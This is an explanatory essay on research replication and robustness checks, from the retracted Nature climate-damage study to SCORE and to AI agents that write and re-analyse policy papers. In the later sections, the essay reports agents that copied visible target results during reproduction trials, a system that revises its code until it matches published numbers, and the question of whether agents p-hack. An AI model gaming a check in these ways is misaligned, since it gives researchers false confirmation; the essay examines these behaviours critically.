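Solomon Hsiang, an economist at Stanford, and the graduate students Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan were suspicious of another figure in the article, a 62 percent loss by 2100 under high emissions. Hsiang told AFP that most people consider even 20 percent a very big number.

The data and code were public, so researchers could run a leave-one-out check, repeating the estimate with each country removed in turn. With 83 countries, this takes 83 reruns of existing code. According to Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss for 2100 from 62 to 23 percent and the mid-century loss from 19 to 6 percent, while removing any other country changed the projections only slightly.

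They then looked at the Uzbek figures. In the dataset, the country's output fell by almost 90 percent in 2000, and output in some regions rose by more than 90 percent in 2010. In the World Bank's figures, Uzbekistan's annual growth over four decades ranged from -0.2 percent to 7.7 percent.

One small country can matter this much because the regression minimizes the sum of squared misses. Suppose growth usually misses the fitted value by 5 percentage points. The regression measures growth in logarithms, so a 90 percent fall is a miss of about 230 points, 46 times as large. Squared, it counts as much as about 2,100 ordinary misses. Attributing even part of the fall to the previous decade's weather can therefore reduce the sum a lot. The projection then applies the resulting estimates to the rest of the world.

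### The wrong exchange rate

The three authors worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), and PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains the fault. The Uzbek data for 1995–1999 came from United Nations reports that measure income by what it can buy. Someone converted these figures into local currency at the market exchange rate, which does not measure buying power.

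Suppose the UN's figures show a region producing $3,000 per person, and 10 som buy as much in Uzbekistan as a dollar buys in the United States. Converting at that rate gives the correct output, 30,000 som per person. But a dollar might trade for 40 som, because many things are cheaper in Uzbekistan, and converting at the market rate gives 120,000 som. If the next year's figure comes from the national statistics office and is a correct 30,000 som, output appears to have fallen by 75 percent when it hasn't changed.

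The real dataset switched to the national office's figures in 2000, the year of the apparent collapse. PIK's explanation doesn't mention the jumps in 2010.

A leave-one-out check can't distinguish a data error from a real disaster. In Iraq, for example, output per person fell by 65 percent in 1991 because of the Gulf War (Schötz, Hassel and Otto 2026, *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*). The critics needed a second source to classify the Uzbek collapse as an error.

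Data for other countries contained similar errors. Schötz and colleagues also found that an earlier version of the same regional database showed output per person in Madrid falling by almost 90 percent in 1995, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. A later version shows it rising by 5 percent. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke reports a similar problem in a 2025 article that attributes $28 trillion of losses to fossil fuel companies. When the data for Honduras switched to a new source in 2001, output in 14 regions appeared to jump by 76 to 395 percent. He calculates that removing those 14 data points, out of more than 20,000, cuts the total losses by a third. Pielke has long criticized this research and his reanalysis hasn't been peer reviewed, but he has posted his data and code.

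### Errors that hide behind each other

Leaving out one country at a time can miss a fault that two countries share, because either one may keep the estimate high while the other is out. A computer could still work through all 3,403 pairs among 83 countries, but there are about 2.4 trillion groups of ten.

A result can also depend on a single observation. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) presents a way to estimate how much a result could change if a small part of the data were removed, without trying every combination. The paper reports that in a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits.

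If removing a short list of observations reverses a result, the result is fragile, and anyone with the list can confirm this by rerunning the analysis once. But failing to find such a list doesn't prove that none exists. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, therefore look for lower bounds, which guarantee that no group smaller than a certain size could reverse the result. These are harder to get because they must rule out every group below that size.

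Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* quotes Bearpark and colleagues as saying that they had not systematically assessed the rest of the data, which covers 82 other countries.

### Six percent or seventeen

The 83 reruns showed that the published estimate depended on bad data, but not what the right estimate was. The 6 percent figure comes from applying the original method without Uzbekistan, and that method might have had other problems.

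Kotz and colleagues published a revision on 6 August 2025, the same day as the critique. They corrected the Uzbek data and dropped every growth rate that compared figures from two different sources. They also changed the controls to let each region's underlying growth follow a curve over time instead of a straight line. The revised projected loss was 17 percent. According to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), the estimated yearly damage fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, or from about six times the cost of limiting warming to about five.

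Hsiang objected in the Daily Herald that scientists shouldn't redesign an experiment until it gives the result they hoped for, and called the approach "antithetical to the scientific method". Pielke (2025) reports in *Too Big to Fail* that when the critics corrected the Uzbek data and changed nothing else, the loss for 2100 fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If so, the new estimate of 17 percent depends heavily on the other changes.

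However, the curved trend is a reasonable choice, because a region's growth may speed up and then slow down for reasons unrelated to the weather, and a straight line can't capture that. Hsiang himself used curved trends in a well-known 2015 study with Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel. He seems to object mainly that Kotz and colleagues chose the new control after they knew the result with the old one. PIK replies that every change answered a point the critics had raised.

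PIK also says that the revised result is less sensitive to Uzbekistan's data, and that removing the country now leaves the estimate inside the main uncertainty range. But that range has widened to 6–31 percent, so the estimate could fall from 17 to 7 percent and still be inside it.

To choose between 6 and 17 percent, a reader has to decide which controls are right, which means redoing much of the original research. Rerunning the code shows which estimate each choice of controls produces, but not how these economies would have grown with different weather.

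### Twenty regions or one and a half

The range widened because of another criticism, unrelated to Uzbekistan. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, argues that the article treated regions of the same country as independent evidence. Schötz works partly at PIK, and he too used the public data and code.

The article's main innovation was to divide each country into about 20 regions on average, which multiplied the number of observations. But regions of one country tend to boom and slump together. Schötz looked at the part of growth that the regression left unexplained and found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. As a rough guide, the average of 20 such regions is only as precise as the average of

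20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

independent ones. When Schötz allowed for this, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. That doesn't mean that warming does no harm, only that these data can't distinguish the estimated harm from chance.

The correction also undermines the date in the headline. Kotz and colleagues called the losses before 2049 "committed" because, until then, the projections for high and low emissions were too close to tell apart statistically. With Schötz's wider margins of error, the two can't be told apart until after 2100. So the 2049 date depended on how precise the estimates seemed, as well as on how the climate responds to emissions.

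In their revision, Kotz and colleagues allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, which produced the range of 6–31 percent. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this didn't resolve the issue, because regions can be correlated for economic reasons at any distance. Kotz and colleagues replied that the correlations fade with distance.

Schötz's figures for the original model suggest how both could be right. Regions more than 1,000 kilometres apart had an average correlation of 0.66 if they were in the same country, which is no lower than for closer pairs. The average was about zero if they were in different countries. Most pairs that far apart are in different countries, so the average correlation over all pairs falls with distance. But a 500-kilometre limit still misses the correlation between regions at opposite ends of Russia or China, so Schötz's argument seems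 stronger.

### The retraction

*Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction and retracted the article on 3 December 2025, with the authors' agreement. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the institute and the authors took full responsibility, thanked all four critics by name and said they would submit a new version for peer review. No peer-reviewed replacement seems to have appeared yet.

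EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that most journals would have asked for a correction instead, because the revised figure was close to the original. That argument depends on accepting the revision, which was still in dispute.

A new version will also face doubts about the whole approach. Guided Civic Revival's *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* describes a reanalysis of three other well-known climate damage studies, whose results also changed with the choice of method. The paper argues against retracting those studies, because a disputable choice is different from a data error, and retracting every article that contains one would remove most of econometrics. But it questions whether anyone can reliably measure the total effect of climate on the economy from this kind of data, and stresses that the damage could be larger than current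 estimates as well as smaller. Schötz and colleagues tested more than 700 weather variables on country-level data and found that average temperature had little power to predict growth in data that wasn't used to fit the model.

### Why the reviewers missed it

*Nature* received the article in January 2023 and accepted it thirteen months later, so the reviewers weren't rushed. One reviewer rightly suspected that the results were too large and, according to the Daily Herald, had "a hard time in believing" them. Tempi's *La catastrofica ritrattazione dello studio ultra catastrofista di "Nature" sul clima* reports that the reviewer suggested looking further for sources of bias, because discredited numbers from prominent journals had caused confusion before. The reviewer approved the article after some exchanges with the authors.

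The authors reasonably explained the large figure by noting that they had used finer data, included more kinds of weather and allowed for longer delays between weather and its effects than earlier studies. They also reported many robustness checks. For example, they varied the number of years over which weather could affect growth and reversed the order in which they adjusted for exchange rates and inflation. But such changes to the method don't remove an error from the data.

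To measure uncertainty, they drew 1,000 random samples of regions, with some regions appearing several times and others not at all. This did change which data they used, but it could hardly have exposed the problem, because if Uzbekistan has a dozen regions in the data, fewer than one sample in 100,000 would leave out all of them. If they had drawn whole countries instead, as Schötz's criticism suggests they could have, more than a third of the samples would have excluded Uzbekistan. The projections would probably have varied so much that somebody would have asked why.

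The critique appeared in *Nature* almost sixteen months after the article was published, and the retraction followed four months later. The central banks' network, the NGFS, had adopted the estimates within seven months of publication. After the critique, the NGFS told users that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results". After the retraction, the NGFS (2025) asked users to bear it in mind when applying the scenarios, and promised a new method for the next long-term set, due at the end of 2026.

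## Repeating 164 social science papers with new evidence

Rerunning the climate regression showed that its result depended on one country's data, but could not show how economies respond to warming. In much of social science, researchers can also gather new evidence, as Broockman and Kalla did in Miami. A programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) did this for a wide range of published findings. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for it, and 865 researchers took part between 2019 and 2026.

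*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's teams tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded for 49.3 percent of them by the most common standard. This standard requires the new result to point in the same direction as the original and to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5 percent of the time.

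### From 3,900 papers to 164

The researchers started with 3,900 papers drawn at random from 62 well-known journals and published between 2009 and 2018. The fields included economics, psychology, education and political science. They picked 600 of these at random as candidates for replication, later added another 900 without a further random draw, and took one or more positive findings from each. A candidate was repeated only if a team was willing and able to do the work, so this last step was not random. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, or about one candidate in nine. Studies that were cheap and quick to repeat were more likely to be included, and nobody knows whether the expensive ones would have replicated more or less often.

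Each team wrote a plan before it began, using the original materials where it could get them. Independent reviewers criticised the plan, as did one of the original authors if any agreed. The team then registered the plan publicly, so it couldn't choose a method after seeing the results. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original study hadn't used. The success rates were similar, at 48 and 51 percent.

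The teams tested 274 claims from the 164 papers, and 55.1 percent of the claims succeeded. The 49.3 percent figure weights every paper equally, however many claims it contributed. This choice resembles the one between counting countries and counting years in the debt spreadsheet. Weighting papers equally makes more sense if claims from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. With that weighting, 40.4 percent of papers showed no significant effect when repeated, and 9.7 percent showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

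The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted as many results as they could into correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so the typical share fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent.

### Thirteen definitions of success

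Statistical significance is only one way to judge a replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 tests, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent depending on the test. To show how the tests can disagree, the table applies six of them to an invented example in which the original study found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people and the replication found 0.10 among 545. All four numbers are SCORE's medians. A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of values that fit a study's data reasonably well, here 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication.

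| Test | Invented pair | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two studies combined show a significant effect? | Yes | 75% |
| Could the effect be large enough for the original study to have had a one in three chance of detecting it? | Yes | 69% |
| Is the new estimate within the range to expect, given the sampling error in both studies? | Yes, barely | 51% |
| Is the new result significant and in the same direction? | Yes | 49% |
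| Is the new estimate inside the original's confidence interval? | No | 39% |
| Is the original estimate inside the replication's confidence interval? | No | 29% |

Combining the studies makes the test easier to pass, because the original result counts as evidence for itself and SCORE selected only positive results. The invented pair would pass this test even if the replication had found a correlation of 0.01. The last two tests limit differences in effect size in both directions, so a replication also fails them if it finds a much larger effect than the original.

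Tyner and colleagues don't name a best test, and the right one seems to depend on what the reader wants to know. A council that wants to know whether bus subsidies raise employment at all could go by significance. If it has to decide whether the extra jobs justify the cost, the size of the effect matters, and an effect less than half as large as promised may count as a failure. The replicating researchers almost always went by significance when they gave their own verdicts.

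A replication with 545 people is a fairly strict check. If the true correlation were zero, the replication would produce a significant result in the original direction only 2.5 percent of the time. If the true correlation were 0.25, it would almost always produce one. By the odds rule, passing favours 0.25 over zero by about 40 to 1. Failing almost rules out 0.25, but a smaller effect is still possible, because a replication of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time.

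These odds apply only if the study's design is sound. If a questionnaire measures the wrong thing, it will probably measure the wrong thing again with new people. Tyner and colleagues make this point and warn against treating a single replication as proof for or against a finding.

### Cheaper checks on the same data

SCORE also tested papers without gathering new evidence. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published numbers in 143 papers. They succeeded precisely for 53.6 percent of the papers and at least approximately for 73.5 percent, meaning within 15 percent of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value, the number used to judge statistical significance.

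The result depended heavily on what the original authors had shared. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 91 percent of papers with both data and code were at least approximately reproducible, compared with 38 percent when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Only 24 percent of the 600 papers the researchers examined had data available.

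In SCORE's robustness study, at least five analysts independently re-analysed the data behind each of 100 papers, choosing their own methods. They reached the original conclusion 74 percent of the time, but only 34 percent of their estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original.

In a separate project, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require authors to post data and code. They could reproduce more than 85 percent of the claims. When they changed the analysis in reasonable ways, 72 percent of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. That share was 78 percent when they changed how the main explanatory variable was measured, but only 45 percent when they changed how the outcome was measured.

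Teams spent an average of 13 active days on an article. The standard deviation was 24 days, so a few teams must have spent far longer than the rest. They read the code as well as rerunning it, and found errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some of these errors didn't affect the conclusions, but others duplicated large numbers of observations or mislabelled which cases had received the treatment. Teams with more coding experience found fewer results to be robust, which suggests that less experienced teams missed some fragile results.

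The median effect was 99 percent as large as the published one in the Brodeur project's re-analyses, but less than half as large in SCORE's replications. The two projects covered different papers, and Brodeur and colleagues looked mostly at recent studies that weren't experiments. In the re-analyses where they added new data, such as a later round of a survey, 87 percent of significant results held up. Still, there is good reason to expect smaller effects in replications than in re-analyses. If a study happened to sample people who showed an unusually strong effect, most reasonable analyses of those people will find it again, so a new sample is needed to remove the influence of luck.

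Passing an easy check may therefore be only weak evidence that a finding will replicate. The Center for Open Science reports that measures of credibility were only weakly related across SCORE. AI may make re-analysis easier still. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models re-analyse 180 published studies, but this doesn't supply new evidence either.

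### Why the check can need more people than the study

The number of people needed to detect an effect rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For a correlation r, this takes about

n ≈ 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

people. For small correlations, z is almost the same as r. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to get there 80 percent of the time.

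Detecting a correlation of 0.25, the size that the original studies typically reported, takes about 123 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.10, the size that SCORE's replications typically found, takes about 780. If each person costs the same to recruit and question, testing for the smaller effect costs more than six times as much.

The original researchers could publish with fewer people if they were lucky. With 206 people, a correlation is significant only if the estimate is at least about 0.14. If the true correlation is 0.10, roughly 30 percent of such studies will reach significance, and their estimates will average 0.18. Journals mostly publish significant results. In 200 of SCORE's papers, about 90 percent of reported findings were significant. So luck and selective publication can exaggerate an effect even if nobody makes a mistake, and a checker may need a much larger sample to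 detect the exaggeration.

Some of the replications counted as failures in the 49.3 percent figure may have missed effects that exist but are much smaller than the original papers claimed. The teams chose samples large enough to detect effects of the original size, with median power of 99.6 percent. But a sample of 545 has only about 65 percent power to detect a true correlation of 0.10.

### Experiments that few people can repeat

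A checker may also have to work out what the original researchers did. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 prominent papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that it repeated only 50 experiments from 23 papers. To decide how large a replication should be, the team needed the size of the original effect and how much the measurements varied, but the data for calculating these were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments.

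A detailed plan didn't guarantee a result. The project published plans for replicating experiments from 29 of the papers and completed the work for 18. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes the other 11. Work on four of them stopped without producing any experimental outcomes, and the rest yielded only partial results because of technical or methodological problems. The project's first articles appeared in 2014 and its final ones in 2021, according to Rodgers and Collings (2021), in *What have we learned?*

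Some social experiments are too expensive for almost anyone to repeat. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, randomly assigned thousands of Americans to insurance plans that covered different shares of their medical bills, and followed them for three to five years. Re-analysing its data takes a computer and some expertise, but repeating it would mean insuring thousands of people for years. Medicine has also changed so much since then that people could reasonably disagree about whether a different result meant the original was wrong.

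### When the conditions have changed

Researchers whose study fails to replicate can raise the same doubt on a much smaller scale. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that showed people material about President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on why the original effect occurred. If it occurred because Obama was in office, using him again would change the experiment even though the materials stayed the same.

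No replication can avoid this problem completely, because the people and the date always differ. If a second city subsidised its buses and employment didn't rise, the consultant could answer that buses there reach fewer jobs. That might be true, but if the consultant can always find some difference between the cities, no failure will count against the claim.

SCORE's teams partly addressed this by asking original authors to review the plans in advance, when they could still object that an important condition had changed. An objection is more convincing before the results are in than afterwards. But someone who objects later can still say which condition matters and test whether it does, for instance by comparing cities where many jobs are near a bus route with cities where few are.

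The results are also evidence against changed conditions as the main explanation. If conditions simply varied between studies, they should strengthen some effects and weaken others, but in SCORE the effect was smaller in the replication for 80 percent of the papers where the researchers could compare sizes. Selective publication would produce this pattern. Changed conditions could too, if the original researchers tended to pick the settings where their effects were strongest, which is plausible for some studies. But an effect that appears only in a carefully chosen setting is a weaker reason to adopt a policy everywhere.

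Tyner and colleagues grant that unrecognised differences may explain some failures. They think the verdict on any single study matters less as evidence accumulates and theories begin to explain why results vary. This is reasonable for science as a whole, but it doesn't help a council that has to vote next month and has only one study and one failed replication.

### Predicting which claims will replicate

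If someone could reliably predict the outcome of a replication from the paper alone, the prediction could replace the replication with less work. SCORE's main purpose was to find out whether people or machines could do this, by testing their predictions against the replication results.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of collecting human forecasts for 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, people answered surveys and traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated. In the repliCATS project, small groups discussed each claim, and a formula combined their estimates.

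Across different ways of scoring the forecasts, Replication Markets classified a median of 73 percent of the tested claims correctly, and repliCATS 68 percent. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, both methods rated the one that replicated higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The test used only 37 replications, so a score of 73 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Even if the true accuracy is 73 percent, a forecast is a lax check. If half of all claims replicate and the forecasters are right 73 percent of the time both about claims that replicate and about claims that don't, a favourable forecast raises the chance that a claim will replicate from 50 to 73 percent. That is useful given how little effort a forecast takes, but more than a quarter of the claims forecast to replicate would still fail.

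Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on earlier replication projects and correctly predicted 71 percent of the outcomes in a new one. Other researchers then used a model to score the replicability of 14,126 psychology papers, as Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* reports. But *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) found that this model's training data contained duplicate papers and that its scores varied with features such as writing style, which don't make a finding replicable. If journals or governments relied on such scores, authors could raise their scores by changing how they write.

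SCORE's own automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested three, which used methods such as markets populated by bots and analysis of a paper's arguments. The systems had some success at imitating the spread of expert opinion, but they couldn't tell which claims replicated, perhaps partly because they were built to predict what experts would say. A newer system might do better, but someone would have to test it on replications that weren't in its training data.

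Forecasts may be more useful for deciding what to replicate. Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, suggest using them to direct scarce replication funds. The Center for Open Science's *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* describes a trial of a similar idea, in which people trade on many published findings and the prices help determine which ones researchers repeat. A council reviewing a set of studies could pay for new evidence on the ones that matter most to its decision and that forecasters doubt. A bad forecast would waste some of the replication budget, but the council wouldn't be relying on it to decide whether a claim is true.

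## Policy studies written by AI and re-analysed by AI

Many policy studies need only a computer and existing data, whereas a replication needs new evidence. AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own, now do such policy studies from start to finish. In Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), agents choose a policy, fetch public data, estimate the policy's effect and write the paper. David Yanagizawa-Drott launched the project at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab in early 2026, according to *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). The project is meant to evaluate some of the many policies that nobody would otherwise study.

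### How Project APE writes a paper

Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* uses Claude Code, a program in which the AI model Claude writes and runs code, for most of the work. Claude proposes policies to study, and other models rank the proposals. Claude then downloads the data, runs the analysis, drafts the paper and revises it after other models review it and audit the code. Eleven models from seven providers take part, and none evaluates its own work. The agents may use only real data, from sources such as the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

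The agents often use "difference-in-differences", the method behind the consultant's bus report, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. In a post copied on Personal Learnings, the economist Scott Cunningham gives his impression that the agents write the papers cautiously and supply code that others can rerun. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, was less impressed by a draft article that Claude Code wrote for him in ten minutes. He thought the statistics were probably right but the interpretation was likely wrong.

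Cunningham later collected 651 of the project's papers and had an OpenAI model analyse them, as Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes. He mainly wanted to know what AI agents treat as persuasive in a policy evaluation. He also asked whether the agents "p-hack", or try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result and report only that one.

P-hacking could produce many false findings at this scale. Suppose none of the 651 policies had any effect. If each paper reported a single planned test, about 33 would show a significant effect at the 5% level by chance. If each agent tried ten independent analyses and reported the best, about 260 would. A manuscript doesn't list the analyses its author dropped, so a reader can detect p-hacking only indirectly, for instance if too many results fall just past the significance threshold. A log of every command the agent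 ran would be better evidence, and software can record one automatically.

### What a tournament win shows

Project APE's papers compete against articles from leading economics journals. A language model picks the better of two papers without being told which one AI wrote. The project swaps the order of the papers in case the model favours whichever comes first. It then rates the papers using TrueSkill, a system designed for video games, in which a paper gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. In February 2026 the judging model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but *Project APE*, a catalogue entry, lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

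A win in the tournament shows that this judge preferred one paper to another. The judge gathers no evidence about the policy, so it wouldn't know that a large hospital opened in the year of the bus subsidy unless the paper mentioned it. The better of two papers can also be wrong, and published articles are an uncertain benchmark because many of their findings don't replicate. The code audits are probably a better check of whether the numbers are right.

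Someone could measure how strongly a win indicates that a paper is sound by writing two versions of the same paper, one with well-chosen comparison cities and one with badly chosen ones. If the judge picked the sound version 60 percent of the time, the odds that the winning version was the sound one would be only 3 to 2.

The judge may also reward qualities that no longer indicate good research. Achim cites a study in which more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for human-written papers, but a lower chance for papers written with AI. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, uses the tournament to ask whether agents do better when they follow kinds of research already common in the literature. If they do, a high rating may partly reflect how familiar a paper looks.

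### Re-analysing 324 finance papers

Agents can also re-analyse papers that people wrote. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents do this for 324 finance and accounting papers based on 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event that affects some people or firms but not others, so researchers can use it much like an experiment of their own. In one pilot programme, for example, US regulators relaxed the rules on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for only some stocks.

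For each paper, the agents worked through these steps:

1. They looked for the authors' data and code, and rebuilt the data from the original databases if they couldn't find both.
2. They tried to reproduce the paper's main estimate.
3. One agent listed every choice that could affect the estimate, such as which firms to include or how to define the outcome. A typical paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them.
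4. Another agent rejected the options it judged invalid, picked the four to eight most important choices, and combined their remaining options in every possible way.
5. A further agent ran all the combinations, and others checked its code.

Each combination is called a specification. A typical paper had 192, the number you get from four choices with two options each, one with three and one with four (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4). The whole project had 62,409. The agents fixed the list for each paper before estimating any alternatives, so they couldn't pick specifications based on their results.

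Of the 324 papers, 306 claimed an effect in a particular direction. The agents reproduced the main estimate for 42 percent of these, meaning that their own estimate had the same sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and a size close to the published one. On average, 25 percent of a paper's specifications had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. Another 43 percent had the published sign but a p-value of 0.10 or higher, and about 31 percent had the opposite sign.

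For comparison, if a policy had no effect and the data were new, about 5 percent of specifications would show a significant effect in the published direction by chance. For the 16 papers that reported no effect, an average of 7 percent of specifications per paper were significant in the direction of the published estimate. Papers that claimed an effect therefore did better than chance. But the agents mostly used the same kind of data as the original studies, so some of that success may come from the same chance patterns that influenced the original results.

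### What a low score can mean

The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises a question about these exercises: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" If only a quarter of a paper's specifications support its claim, the claim may be fragile, but the low share could have other explanations.

Some claims do depend on one debatable choice. Gao and Xiao describe a "Paper A" about a law that states adopted on different dates. Their agents accepted three statistical methods for handling this. The published result held in all the specifications that used one method, 81 percent of those that used another, and 2 percent of those that used the third. A single choice was similarly decisive in 16 percent of the papers. The agents also picked out the choices that most threatened each claim, and found that the papers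 didn't mention 42 percent of them.

A real effect can also get a low score. Suppose the bus subsidy raised employment by 2 percent, and the consultant's estimate is also 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. Another defensible but noisier measure of employment might give the same estimate with twice the standard error. That result is only 1.25 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.21, so it counts against the consultant even though the estimate is correct.

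The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers, and for 77 papers they had to use a substitute for at least one of the original sources. The table shows how often they reproduced the main estimate.

| Papers claiming an effect | Main estimates reproduced |
|---|---|
| Authors' data or code found | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Neither found | 113 of 287 (39%) |
| Original data sources | 104 of 232 (45%) |
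| At least one substitute source | 24 of 73 (33%) |

Even with the original sources, the agents often ended up with different observations. When they failed to reproduce an estimate and sample sizes could be compared, their sample size differed from the published one by more than 1 percent in 87 percent of cases. The published description of the sample may have been too vague, the database may have changed since, or the agent may have misread the instructions.

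Agents also make plain mistakes. The first round of code audits found critical errors in 49 papers, which other agents then fixed. At the end, 108 less severe but still serious problems remained across 69 papers, and 14 of those problems could change the estimates. The auditors were agents too, so they may have missed other errors.

The clearest evidence of fragility comes from the papers whose main estimates the agents could reproduce. In these papers, the authors' own specification supported the claim 81 percent of the time when the agents could identify it. The figure is below 100 percent mainly because the agents often used a stricter test of significance than the authors had. It fell to 64 percent when the agents changed one choice and to 47 percent when they changed three or more. Wrong data can't easily explain this decline, because the agents used the same rebuilt data throughout.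 Some of the changes, however, may only have added noise.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a companion study of ten papers, avoided most of the data problems by starting from the files that the original authors had deposited. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten papers. In five of them, though, the authors had claimed that a result was robust in some way, and their own data didn't support the claim. Each assessment took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars.

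### Rebuilding a result from its description

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can reproduce results when the right answers are known. It used 48 economics and political science papers whose numbers people had already reproduced. Each agent received the original data, a description of the methods and empty tables to fill in, but not the authors' code or results. In preliminary trials where agents could see the results, they often copied them.

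Between 75 and 91 percent of the coefficients the agents produced had the published sign, depending on the model and the software it ran in. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68 percent of the time, so these rates are less impressive than they sound. For the best agent, more than 80 percent of coefficients were also within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values. These figures leave out the coefficients that the agents failed to produce, about a fifth of the total on average.

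Since people had already reproduced these papers, a mismatch didn't mean that the published numbers were wrong. Many mismatches seem to have come from vague descriptions. For example, one paper didn't specify which code stood for Democrats in its data, so one agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. However, an AI model did most of this diagnosis, and people confirmed only 33 of the 49 explanations they checked.

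The agents' results also varied between runs. When Kohler and colleagues gave the same agent the same task again, 25 to 32 percent of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single failed attempt to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against it.

In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) describe a system that compares its output with the published table and revises its code until the two match closely or it runs out of attempts. They used it to reproduce key results from a well-known sociology paper. A match can show that some reading of the methods leads to the published numbers. But because the system keeps revising its code to match those numbers, it may reach them through a different analysis from the original, so a match is less convincing than one from an agent that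 didn't know the target.

### When several agents agree

One way to catch an agent's mistakes is to have several agents do the same job. In *Claude Code 24*, Cunningham suggests running an analysis in three programming languages and comparing the results. If each version has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000.

That works well for slips in the code. But suppose four of those five percentage points come from a misreading of the paper that all three versions share. Then all three will give the same wrong answer about 4 percent of the time, so agreement reduces the risk only from 5 percent to about 4.

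A pilot for the ten-paper study shows how this can happen. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents the same records of trades in an investment fund and asked them to test six hypotheses. For the hypothesis about how trading volume had changed, some agents measured volume in shares and others in dollars, and this choice accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in their answers. The middle half of all the estimates covered a range of almost 11 percentage points a year. Among agents that had chosen the same measure, the middle half covered a quarter of a point or less. This close agreement showed that the agents had done the same calculation correctly, but not that their measure was the right one.

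Different versions of Claude also consistently preferred particular measures, and the agents as a group tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had on a similar task. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of answers. The spread became much smaller when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they imitated them. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily have mistaken the resulting agreement for independent confirmation.

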